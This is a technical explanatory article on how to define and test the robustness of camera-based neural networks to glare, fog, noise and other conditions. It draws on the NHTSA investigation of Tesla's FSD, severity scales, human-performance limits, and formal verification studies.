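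Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The alleged defect in FSD involves this software as well as poor vision in glare. NHTSA suspects that the software fails to detect the deterioration or to warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, warnings came immediately before the impact or not at all. A driver who takes two seconds to respond at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres, so a warning has to come early to help.

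Tesla began to develop an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, Tesla has also said publicly that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means that the network reads raw sensor values, it could preserve differences that later image processing would discard, but it could not distinguish between two saturated pixels.

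Tesla says publicly that the system copes with such conditions under supervision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether these statements imply more capability than the system has. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), which is critical of the company, quotes Musk's argument for removing radar, which is that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful signal and that cameras alone are safer.

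Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting and the details of each crash. Transport Topics reported in March that the analysis could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, but no recall or closure of the case appears to have followed by early December.

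The investigation is strong evidence that glare, fog and dust belong in the perturbation set for any camera-based system that drives a car on public roads. NHTSA calls them "relatively common", and Tesla presumably built its detection software because it expected the cameras' view to deteriorate. The investigation is much weaker evidence of how dangerous glare is. The published summaries do not divide the nine crashes between glare, fog and dust, and nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in each, so a crash rate for glare is impossible to calculate. There may also have been more than nine crashes, because NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

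It is also unclear whether the cameras lost the information or the network failed to use it. Either failure would explain why, in some of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the videos. If a person can see the vehicle in the recorded frames, the network should have detected it, and the robustness analysis should include glare of that strength and require a correct answer. If glare has completely hidden the vehicle, the system needed to decline to answer or use another sensor.

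## How severe should each condition be allowed to get?

Any vision system fails once the glare or haze is strong enough, so a perturbation set must limit how severe each condition can get. That limit can determine whether the system is judged robust. The Airbus taxiing classifier, for example, provably kept its answer on most images under slight contrast changes, but on only about a fifth under strong ones. Each severity limit is therefore a requirement that engineers need to justify. They can base it on convention, on measurements from where the system will operate, on what a verifier can prove, or on what people can still recognise.

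### The five levels of ImageNet-C

Many researchers use the severity levels of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, frost and fog, to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption has five levels, because real corruptions vary in intensity. They describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing" and cite no measurements of weather or cameras to support that range.

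Fog shows why level 3 has no physical unit. The software generates a random cloud pattern and blends it into the photograph. *Transformations Collection*, an online list of image-altering functions, gives the pattern's two parameters as "scale" and "wibbledecay". Neither is a distance, and the software doesn't account for how far away objects are, so a car 10 metres away can fade as much as the hill behind it. An engineer whose ODD allows visibility down to 500 metres can't tell whether level 3 fog is within that limit.

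The levels aren't equivalent across corruptions either. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a brightness change does, so they divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, for example, makes 66% as many errors as AlexNet on fog and 57% as many on brightness. These ratios help researchers compare networks, but they don't relate a level to conditions on a road.

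The highest severity level may also corrupt an image so much that its label no longer applies. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representations, leaves out level 5 because the corruption often obscures the object.

A newer benchmark, *LAION-C*, sets its levels by difficulty. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that modern networks' scores on ImageNet-C were levelling off, probably because their training pictures from the web already contained similar noise and blur. They created six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and stickers, and adjusted the highest level until either people or a particular network did no better than chance. These levels are good for ranking networks, but an engineer needs another reason to require one of them for a runway camera.

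### Visibility in metres

Fog has a well-documented link between a field measurement and the pixels. In the standard formula, each pixel is a mixture of the scene and the fog:

> x′ᵢ = xᵢ·tᵢ + A(1 − tᵢ), where tᵢ = e^(−β·dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance to the object shown in pixel i, and tᵢ is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. A is the brightness of the fog, and β is larger for thicker fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, so visibility is ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. An engineer can therefore calculate β from a weather station's visibility reading.

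*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used this formula to add fog to photographs of streets. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. *SynFog* (2024) uses the same three distances and matches them to the heavy, thick and dense fog classes of a Chinese national standard. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) still uses the conversion.

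A physical unit makes a limit easier to check, but someone still has to justify the number. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated driving scenes with visibility of 165, 100 and 50 metres. They chose these levels for a dataset, not from records of fog where a car would operate. For a real system, the engineer would take the lowest visibility the ODD permits and check local weather records to see how often fog reduces visibility below that limit.

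The formula also shows when fog has removed the information a detector needs. Suppose a car 100 metres away differs in brightness from its background by 0.2. Fog multiplies that difference by t. With visibility of 100 metres the difference is 0.01, and with visibility of 50 metres it is 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. FogDrive nevertheless keeps the same annotations at every fog level, including those for vehicles up to 100 metres away. In the thickest fog, a camera-based detector may therefore be penalised for missing a car that no such detector could find.

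Radar could still find that car. Panwar and colleagues leave the radar data unaltered because radar waves, about 4 millimetres long, are much larger than fog droplets and pass through fog almost unaffected. The highest severity at which a correct answer can reasonably be expected therefore depends on the vehicle's sensors.

Other conditions have measurable severities too. An engineer can calculate the sun's elevation from the date, time and location, and use it to set the length of a shadow or the position of glare. A light meter measures illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface. At a fixed exposure time and aperture, the number of electrons in each pixel is proportional to the illuminance, so the engineer can use the meter reading to set the noise level.

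Fog is often less uniform than the formula assumes. A weather station may record a visibility of 500 metres while a denser patch lies across the runway. The formula also needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which a simulator provides exactly but an engineer has to estimate for a photograph. *SynFog* attributes holes and abrupt edges in synthetic fog to errors in these estimates. A limit based on measured visibility can therefore still produce unrealistic images if the fog model is inaccurate.

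### The largest severity a verifier can prove

An engineer can also raise the severity until the proofs stop succeeding and report the last value that worked. That value shows how much the network can withstand, but it doesn't measure how severe conditions will be in use. If the engineer then adopts it as the requirement, the network is certain to pass, because the requirement was taken from its own results.

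The most severe condition under which robustness can be proved may differ greatly from the most severe condition the system will meet in use. For the runway detector that Cohen and colleagues studied, the proofs began to fail at noise far weaker than that of an ordinary sensor. The provable limit also depends on the verification method, so a better method can raise it even if the network and operating conditions stay the same.

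The provable limit is useful when the engineer compares it with a requirement set beforehand. Suppose the ODD permits visibility down to 300 metres, but the network is proven robust only down to 400 metres. Reporting only the 400-metre limit would hide the shortfall. With both figures, the engineer can decide whether to retrain the network, look for a better verifier, or narrow the ODD and make the vehicle detect when fog cuts visibility below 400 metres.

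### What people can still recognise

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the limit on human performance. They argue that a change to a picture that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's. Applying this rule required a common scale for different changes, because the same parameter value can have opposite effects on different pictures. For example, the same increase in brightness may make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but hide it in a pale one.

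Their scale starts from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original picture survives in the altered one. A VIF of 1 means perfect quality compared with the original. They define the visual change as

> Δv = 1 − VIF

with two exceptions. Δv is 0 if a second formula finds the change invisible to people, and also if VIF is above 1, which means that the change has improved the picture. In a poster on the work, Hu, Marsso and colleagues give examples of frost with Δv of 0.005, which is barely noticeable, 0.71, which they consider reasonable, and 0.96, at which people can't recognise the object.

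About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. For each of eight transformations, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five answers per picture, or 80,000 in total. They sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find where people's performance first dropped significantly.

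The result is a human-tolerated range for each of two requirements:

- *Correctness-preservation*: within the range, the network's accuracy on altered pictures must be at least as high as on the originals.
- *Prediction-preservation*: within the range, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is very slight. Engineers can check this without knowing the correct answers.

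A network that meets only the first may get different pictures right before and after the change. One that meets only the second may consistently repeat its mistakes. For ImageNet photographs, the upper limits on Δv were:

| Transformation | Correctness | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
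| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The brightness limits are uncertain, because the paper also gives them as 0.80 and 0.86. The limits are also specific to one set of pictures. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, both frost limits fell to 0.61. An engineer can't simply apply the 0.84 to a runway camera, and Hu and colleagues say a different kind of image needs a new experiment.

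None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but that result covers shortfalls of very different sizes. For Gaussian noise on ImageNet photographs, the best network's estimated accuracy fell from 99.70% to 99.59%, while for contrast on CIFAR-10, the worst network's fell from 99.36% to 91.33%. Several ImageNet networks did slightly better than the prediction target, but not by enough to establish a pass with 95% confidence.

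Checking both requirements also revealed a problem that accuracy alone would not have shown. On a standard set of JPEG-compressed pictures, one network ranked second of seven for both accuracy and preserving correctness, but last for preserving its predictions.

Meeting both requirements would not have certified the network as robust, because they concern averages over sampled pictures. A network can meet them and still fail on some members of a perturbation set.

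### How fifty transformations became eight

Hu and colleagues began with 50 distinct transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations. They kept the 45 that matched a hazard in the CV-HAZOP checklist, then the 31 of those whose severity could vary continuously. Finally, they chose one transformation for each type of hazard, which left the eight in the table and included neither shadow nor glare.

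The *Transformations Collection* list, whose totals differ slightly from the paper's, helps to explain why shadow, sun flare and fog were left out. The team rejected Albumentations' random shadow as "not realistic", which is fair because it ignores the sun and the objects in the scene. Sun flare and fog were eligible, but flare shares its hazard types with brightness and contrast, and fog shares one with frost, so choosing one transformation per type would have removed them. This saves money on experiments, but a limit for uniform brightness is weak evidence about glare that hides one part of a picture. A limit for frost on a window is also weak evidence about fog, because fog thickens with distance and frost does not.

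Later work has not filled these gaps. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 corruptions with 7,718 participants, but again omitted shadow, glare and fog. It also found that the benchmark's pictures at the conventional levels covered only 33% to 59% of the Δv scale for the nine ImageNet-C corruptions compared. For Gaussian noise, the pictures almost completely missed changes below 0.5.

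Vehicles usually need object detection, which adds the task of finding where an object is. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) splits detection into locating objects and classifying the ones located, with a human-based requirement for each. It proves that a detector that meets both requirements also meets the requirement for the whole task, though the converse need not hold. The abstract published by the ESEC/FSE (2023) conference reports tests of 13 detectors. Two detectors both scored 0.39 overall for finding people, but one satisfied the location requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the classification requirement to 0.84, while the other reached 0.81 and 0.73. The human experiments covered only frost and brightness, according to the project's *Human Experiment* page.

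### Is human performance a safe limit?

Human performance is a poor upper limit for glare. Human drivers also fail in strong sun, which is why British police have a code for it in collision records. An engineer who tests only up to the glare at which people stop recognising a car will leave out some of the most dangerous driving conditions.

The experiments also measure what people see in a recorded picture rather than what a driver sees through a windscreen. If a cheap camera clips the bright part of a scene, participants can't recognise a car there, although a driver might have, so a worse camera makes the limit more lenient. The test is also harder than driving in that a driver can look for longer than 200 milliseconds.

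Human performance may also be too low a standard for a machine. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best networks matched or outperformed the best person on the artificial distortions. Shen and colleagues found that no network matched human accuracy over the whole range of changes, but three did better than people under very heavy Gaussian noise, with Δv above 0.85. Both results show that images can still contain usable information at severities where people fail, though neither shows that a network can see through glare. There is even less reason to stop at the human limit when a vehicle also has radar.

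Hu and colleagues can fairly reply that human performance sets a minimum. They require the machine to cope with at least the changes that people tolerate, and an engineer may require more. The engineer has to use the ODD and field measurements to decide how much more. Within the severity that the ODD permits, the system should give the right answer wherever people can. Where people fail, as in blinding glare, it may refuse to answer, but only if its sensors capture too little information. Human performance then helps to decide which output is acceptable, but the analysis still covers every severity that the ODD permits.

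### Four limits for the same fog

The three-pixel classifier can show how much the choice matters. Suppose pixel 1 shows something 20 metres away, the other two show things 100 metres away, and the fog has a brightness of 0.9. The fog formula turns the score into

> 1.6e^(−100β) − 0.9e^(−20β)

Thicker fog lowers the score by brightening the two distant pixels. The classifier's answer becomes wrong when β reaches about 0.0072, which corresponds to a visibility of 417 metres. Suppose the ODD permits visibility down to 250 metres and an experiment finds people reliable down to 200 metres. Both numbers are invented, since the experiments above did not test fog. The classifier would fail under either of these limits and pass only if the limit were taken from the verifier.

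| Source of the limit | Lowest visibility in the set | What a pass would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Convention (thickest Foggy Cityscapes level) | 150 m | The classifier withstands the same fog as others that pass at this level, whatever the fog is like at the site |
| Field measurement (ODD minimum) | 250 m | The answer for this base image is right in any uniform fog that the ODD permits |
| Largest provable severity | 417 m | Nothing about fitness for use, because the classifier's own result set the limit |
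| Human performance | 200 m | The answer for this base image is right in any fog where people are reliable, but thicker fog is untested |

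## Does robustness to one condition carry over to another?

Once engineers have set a severity limit for every condition, they can skip analysing one condition if its perturbation set lies inside that of another to which the network is robust. For example, a noise ball contains brightness shifts of the same size. Few pairs of realistic conditions are related in this way, and when they are not, robustness to one is often a poor guide to robustness to the other.

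### Haze and noise on the same road signs

A 2021 study, *DeepCert*, compared several conditions on the same networks. Its formula for uniform haze is

> x′ᵢ = (1 − ε)xᵢ + εC

Here C is the colour of the haze and ε is its severity, whereas in earlier formulas ε was a noise radius. The picture is unaltered at ε = 0 and becomes a solid block of colour C at ε = 1. This is the fog formula with the same t for every pixel, as if everything in the scene were equally far away.

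The method uses binary search to find the severity at which a network fails. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the network at the midpoint. If the network answers correctly, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. The search stops after nine halvings, when the interval is narrower than 0.002.

The team trained six networks to read seven speed-limit signs from small colour images. For the two simplest, 1A and 1B, they also used the verifier Marabou to find noise and haze limits on 30 images of one sign, and published six of the results:

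| Image | Noise limit, 1A | Noise limit, 1B | Haze limit, 1A | Haze limit, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On images 4 and 52, network 1B withstands more noise but 1A withstands more haze. On image 114, the two networks have equal noise limits, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. The noise limits take only three values, 0.004 apart, probably because of the search's step size, so limits that look equal may differ. The six images are a selection, so they don't show how often the order reverses.

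The three-pixel classifier from earlier, with its score of 3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃, helps to explain the reversal. It fails when noise reaches 0.117. Haze of any colour changes its score to 0.7(1 − ε), because the weights sum to zero, so it stays right until the haze hides the picture completely, at ε = 1. A second classifier is right as long as pixel 2 is below 0.6. Pixel 2 starts at 0.4, so the classifier withstands noise up to 0.2, but haze with a colour of 0.9 raises the pixel to 0.6 at ε = 0.4. The second classifier therefore withstands more noise than the first but less haze. Noise can push each pixel in whichever direction does most harm, while haze moves all the pixels towards one colour, so their effects on the score can cancel out.

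The ranking of the larger networks also changed with the condition. Network 3A was the most accurate on clear pictures, at 98.8%, and under most levels of haze, but 3B was more accurate at haze levels above about 0.7. Network 3B also did better than 3A when the team increased the contrast. Network 2B was relatively robust to haze but did poorly with increased contrast.

At ε = 1, haze turns every sign into the same solid colour, which both 3A and 3B classify as a 50 km/h sign. Real 50 km/h signs therefore appeared almost immune to haze, because they counted as correct even when nobody could read them. An engineer can check for this by running the network on a blank picture and seeing which class it predicts.

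The binary search can also miss a failure. It works only if a network that fails at one severity fails at every higher one. In one exception, a network mistook a truck in a CIFAR-10 photograph for a car at a haze of 0.0723, recognised it again by 0.18, and failed again at 0.365. The search found a correct answer at 0.25 and tested only higher severities after that, so it reported 0.365. Marabou found the failure at 0.0723 because it checks the whole range.

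Networks from 2026 are just as uneven across conditions. In tests for *COD10K-C* (2026), four detectors of camouflaged objects kept about 97% of their usual score under artificial fog, but one of them lost 22.8% under Gaussian noise. *ODF-Net* (2026) presents a method that raised average accuracy over 15 corruptions by 2.3 to 6.2 percentage points, mostly by improving results on noise and blur, but the unmodified networks did better on fog in three of the four settings.

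### Do software filters predict real weather?

Researchers often test networks on artificial fog or snow because real examples are hard to collect. These tests are useful only if robustness to artificial conditions carries over to natural ones.

Early results were discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Because a network that is better in general will usually score higher on altered pictures too, they measured *effective robustness*, which is a network's accuracy on the altered pictures minus the typical accuracy there of networks that do equally well on ordinary ones. The correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, was only 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match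 and 0 no relationship.

That is good evidence that a high score on artificial corruptions does not indicate general robustness. It is weaker evidence on whether artificial fog predicts real fog, because the new photographs differed in many small ways rather than specifically in their weather.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compared training methods that add altered pictures to the training set. They used a neural network's internal representation of the pictures to measure how similar the alterations were to each test corruption. Training on more similar alterations usually led to fewer errors on that corruption. For example, training on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, which look like motion blur, helped with motion blur.

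Mintun and colleagues then built a benchmark of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training with patches of noise had cut the error rate on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on the new corruptions it cut the rate only from 57.7% to 56.6%. Every training method of this kind that they tested did worse on the new benchmark. They suggest that existing benchmarks might fail to represent glare.

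More recent work compares each artificial condition with its natural counterpart. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the networks' scores on artificially altered pictures, all at severity level 3, with their scores on photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

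| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions on average, though not for every condition. The average may overstate their reliability, because better networks tend to score higher everywhere and the study didn't adjust for accuracy in clear weather, as Taori and colleagues did. Even without that adjustment, artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better.

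*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested systems that work out a camera's path from its video, including two that use neural networks, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. DPVO was more accurate than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons with ordinary image filters, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons with effects that used depth or other physical structure. An engineer could therefore choose a different system depending on how fog or darkness was simulated.

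They then used real drives to check effects that combined two changes. DROID-SLAM did better on a rainy drive and on a winter morning, as the tests with artificial rain and fog had predicted. On a cloudy evening, DPVO was better by 10.9 metres, although the artificial change of light had favoured DROID-SLAM by 5.5 metres. Two of the three predictions were therefore correct, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. The evidence is also weak either way because there was only one real drive per condition, and the real and artificial tests used different routes.

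Simple filters may sometimes be able to stand in for depth-aware ones. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues tested person detectors with haze and defocus calculated from stereo images, which give the distance to each object. In some cases they could predict robustness to these effects without the distances. They also found that performance could collapse after changes that people barely notice. Engineers can lower a detector's confidence threshold to include people detected with low confidence, but this also produces more false alarms. In the paper's worst examples, under moderate blur and haze, finding the person meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms. A detector that used to raise one false alarm in 10,000 pictures would raise between one in every ten pictures and ten in every picture.

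Current video models also change rank between artificial and real weather. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about driving videos with rain, snow, fog or darkness. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B in all four artificial conditions and lost to it in all four real ones. The real and artificial tests used different videos and questions, which may account for some of the reversal.

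Training on the artificial videos nevertheless raised another model's accuracy on the real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%, though some of this gain may have come from practice with the type of question. Artificial weather can therefore be useful for training even when it is unreliable for choosing between networks. An engineer choosing a network for a foggy airport should compare the candidates on photographs of real fog.

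### Which changes made two driving systems fail?

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two kinds of driving system on 32 of the 38 perturbation categories in their inventory. The first, SegFormer, labels each pixel of a road scene, and they scored it by intersection over union (IoU). The second, DAVE-2, steers a simulated car and controls its speed. They trained and tested DAVE-2 separately in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with 50 drives per perturbation in each (ten roads at five severities). They set the highest severity by eye, just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene.

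| Perturbation | SegFormer, average IoU | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise, which scatters very bright and dark pixels over the picture, was one of the two worst perturbations for SegFormer but had little effect on DAVE-2's success rate. Contrast had no effect on SegFormer but caused a failure in almost half of the Donkey Car drives. Snow stopped 35 of the 50 drives in Udacity but only two in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference between simulators to how the simulated cars move. The scenery and the separately trained networks may also have contributed. A list of the most dangerous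 conditions for one system is a weak basis for leaving conditions out of another's perturbation set.

They also conclude that every category exposes weaknesses, which is only loosely true. Zigzag lines did not stop any drives or change SegFormer's score, although they made DAVE-2's steering less steady.

The team then retrained both systems on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. On a harder set of roads, the share of drives DAVE-2 completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. However, DAVE-2's steering became less steady in most conditions.

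Some of this improvement probably came from the additional scenes and roads in the retraining data, since both systems also improved in clear weather, where DAVE-2's success rate rose from 64% to 78%. A comparison with systems retrained on the same roads without perturbations would have separated the effect of the added data from that of the perturbations. But the gain in fog was three times as large, so the perturbed pictures very likely helped. The perturbations included fog and snow filters, so the result shows that training on filters helps with a simulator's weather. It is weaker evidence of robustness to conditions that the systems had never seen in any form.

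### Two conditions at once

A network can be robust to noise alone and to haze alone and still fail when both are present, as the shadow-and-glare example and the Airbus results suggested. Haze of 0.5 lowers the three-pixel classifier's score from 0.7 to 0.35. Noise of up to 0.08 per pixel lowers it by at most 6 × 0.08 = 0.48, from 0.7 to 0.22. In either case the score stays positive and the answer is correct. With both haze and noise, the score can fall to 0.35 − 0.48 = −0.13, which makes the answer wrong.

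This classifier is safe only when 6δ is less than 0.7(1 − ε), where δ is the limit on the noise and ε is the haze. Separate analyses would show that it is safe under haze alone below 1 and under noise alone below about 0.117, but it is safe for only half of the combinations within those two limits.

The order of the two changes also matters. With a real camera, light passes through the haze before the sensor adds noise, and the calculation above follows that order. If a program adds the noise first, the haze weakens the noise along with the scene, so the lowest score is 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 and the classifier passes at the same severities.

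One condition can also cancel the effect of another. The second classifier, which needs pixel 2 to be darker than 0.6, fails at a haze of 0.5 because the pixel rises to 0.65. If the camera also underexposes the picture by 20%, the pixel drops to 0.52 and the answer is right again. Tests of combinations can therefore miss a failure that occurs under one condition alone, so the engineer needs to test conditions both separately and together.

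### Choosing which combinations to test

The number of tests grows quickly when conditions are combined. For each base image, testing ten conditions one at a time at five severities takes 50 tests. The 45 possible pairs, each with 25 combinations of severities, add 1,125 tests, and the 120 possible groups of three add another 15,000. If any number of conditions can occur together, there are 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million, because each condition can be absent or at one of five severities.

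Engineers in other fields often use pairwise testing to reduce the number of tests. Each test sets all ten conditions at once and covers 45 pairs of settings, so a few dozen tests can cover all 1,125. The method works less well for pictures. Ten simultaneous perturbations may leave nothing recognisable, and a wrong answer is then not evidence of a flaw in the network. If the picture is still readable and the network fails, the engineer has to find out which of the ten conditions caused the failure. Pairwise testing also leaves most combinations of three or more settings untested.

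It makes more sense to start with conditions that share a cause. In low light, for example, a camera's exposure settings can produce noise, low contrast and defocus together (Drenkow, 2026, *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness*). *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, includes six mixtures designed around situations such as a backlit moving scene or a hazy distant view. Each has one main condition at its usual severity and others at milder levels, which makes the mixture less likely to hide the answer. An engineer can also drop combinations that the weather rules out, such as dense fog with sharp shadows.

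Robustness to one mixture of conditions may not carry over to another. *ReLATE* (2026) describes a method for locating a drone by matching its pictures to satellite images. Over eight mixtures, its top match was correct 5.78 percentage points more often than an earlier method's, and it was the most robust on average. But it was not the best under darkness, rain and fog together, so an operator who expects that mixture should test for it specifically.

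### Searching for harmful chains on a railway

When there are too many combinations of conditions to test, an engineer can search for the harmful ones. Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) did this in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* for a network that marks the rails in pictures taken from the front of a train. Despite the title, their method is falsification, not formal verification.

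An optimiser chose six of 12 perturbations, put them in order and set their strengths. It applied this chain to a group of similar pictures, measured how much the network's IoU fell, and used the result to choose a better chain. To rule out trivial failures such as a completely grey picture, the team limited each setting to a value that, on its own, lowered IoU by about 1% on average over the whole dataset. They divided 8,500 pictures into 30 groups and gave the optimiser 5,000 attempts on each group.

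The chains lowered the average IoU by between 0.08 and 0.65. Pictures of yellow fields were among the least affected, and those taken at night or in tunnels were the most. Snowy scenes with a windscreen wiper in view lost 0.44. Blur appeared in the worst chain for every group, usually near the beginning.

These losses are far greater than six separate losses of 1% would suggest, but combining the perturbations may not explain all of the difference. The 1% limit applied to each setting rather than each perturbation, and rain alone had six settings. The loss was also averaged over all the pictures, so a change that caused a 1% loss overall could cause a much larger one at night. Testing each perturbation alone on the night pictures, with all its settings at their limits, would show how much of the 0.65 came from combining them.

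Some of the chains are also physically impossible. For the snowy scenes with a wiper, the worst chain applied blur and noise before rain, so the raindrops had none of the camera's noise. The optimiser also tended to add snow late, probably because later perturbations would have weakened it, but real snow affects the light before it reaches the lens. Fixing the order to follow the light, from weather to lens to sensor, would make the failures more realistic and reduce the number of possible chains, not counting differences in strength, from 665,280 to 924.

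## Can rendered or learned images define the set better than formulas?

Some conditions, such as wet snow stuck to a road sign or a street at dusk, are hard to write as a formula. An engineer can instead train a neural network to imitate the condition from examples, or generate the altered images in a simulator. In both cases a few numbers must still control the images, because a verifier needs a set with known limits.

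### Learning a set from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter start from pairs of pictures that show the same scene with and without the condition. They use these to train a generator, a network g that takes a clean picture x and a short list of numbers z, called the code, and produces a changed picture. The perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from x while the code stays within a limit:

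> S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the code (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), and ε sets the severity. During training, a second network takes both pictures of a pair and compresses the difference into a code. The generator must rebuild the changed picture from the clean one and the code. Training also penalises unusual codes, so the codes for most real changes end up within a moderate distance of zero. Wong and Kolter prove that if training makes the rebuilding error and the penalty small enough, the set contains a close approximation of the changed picture. They call this the *necessary subset* property. For new scenes, the engineer has to measure how close the approximation is.

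They measured the error for lighting on a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and found an average of 0.006. If this is a mean squared error and pixels run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.08, or 20 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. A proof over the learned set would cover an image close to the real photograph, but not the photograph itself.

The limit ε has no physical unit, so an engineer can say what share of the example pictures it covers, but not how thick a fog it represents. For a set learned from 12 software corruptions, limits of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 were chosen to include the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted pictures.

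The generators also seem to have reproduced software filters better than real light. A classifier trained on generated corruptions got 90.5% of corrupted test pictures right, compared with 87.7% for one trained on the original corruptions. A network that labels materials under changing light scored 41.5% with generated pictures and 45.2% with real photographs.

### Proofs over a learned set

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used generators of this kind for formal verification. They connected the generator's output to the classifier's input to form one long network. The base image is fixed and only the code varies, within a set range, so the verifier bounds the code much as it bounds b in the Airbus brightness layer.

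Most image generators end with an S-shaped function that squeezes each pixel to between 0 and 1, so a 28×28 picture of a digit has 784 of these curves. Verifiers handle straight lines better than curves, so the team's method first encloses each curve between two straight lines. If the verifier then finds a counterexample that the true curves rule out, the method adds a line with one bend that excludes it, and the verifier tries again. For one pair of networks, this raised the average provable limit on the code from 0.139 to 0.157.

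For each condition, they tried to certify 100 correctly classified pictures and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table shows how many they certified for some of the conditions.

| Condition | Code limit 0.1 | Code limit 0.2 | Code limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Small photographs: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
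| Small photographs: blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

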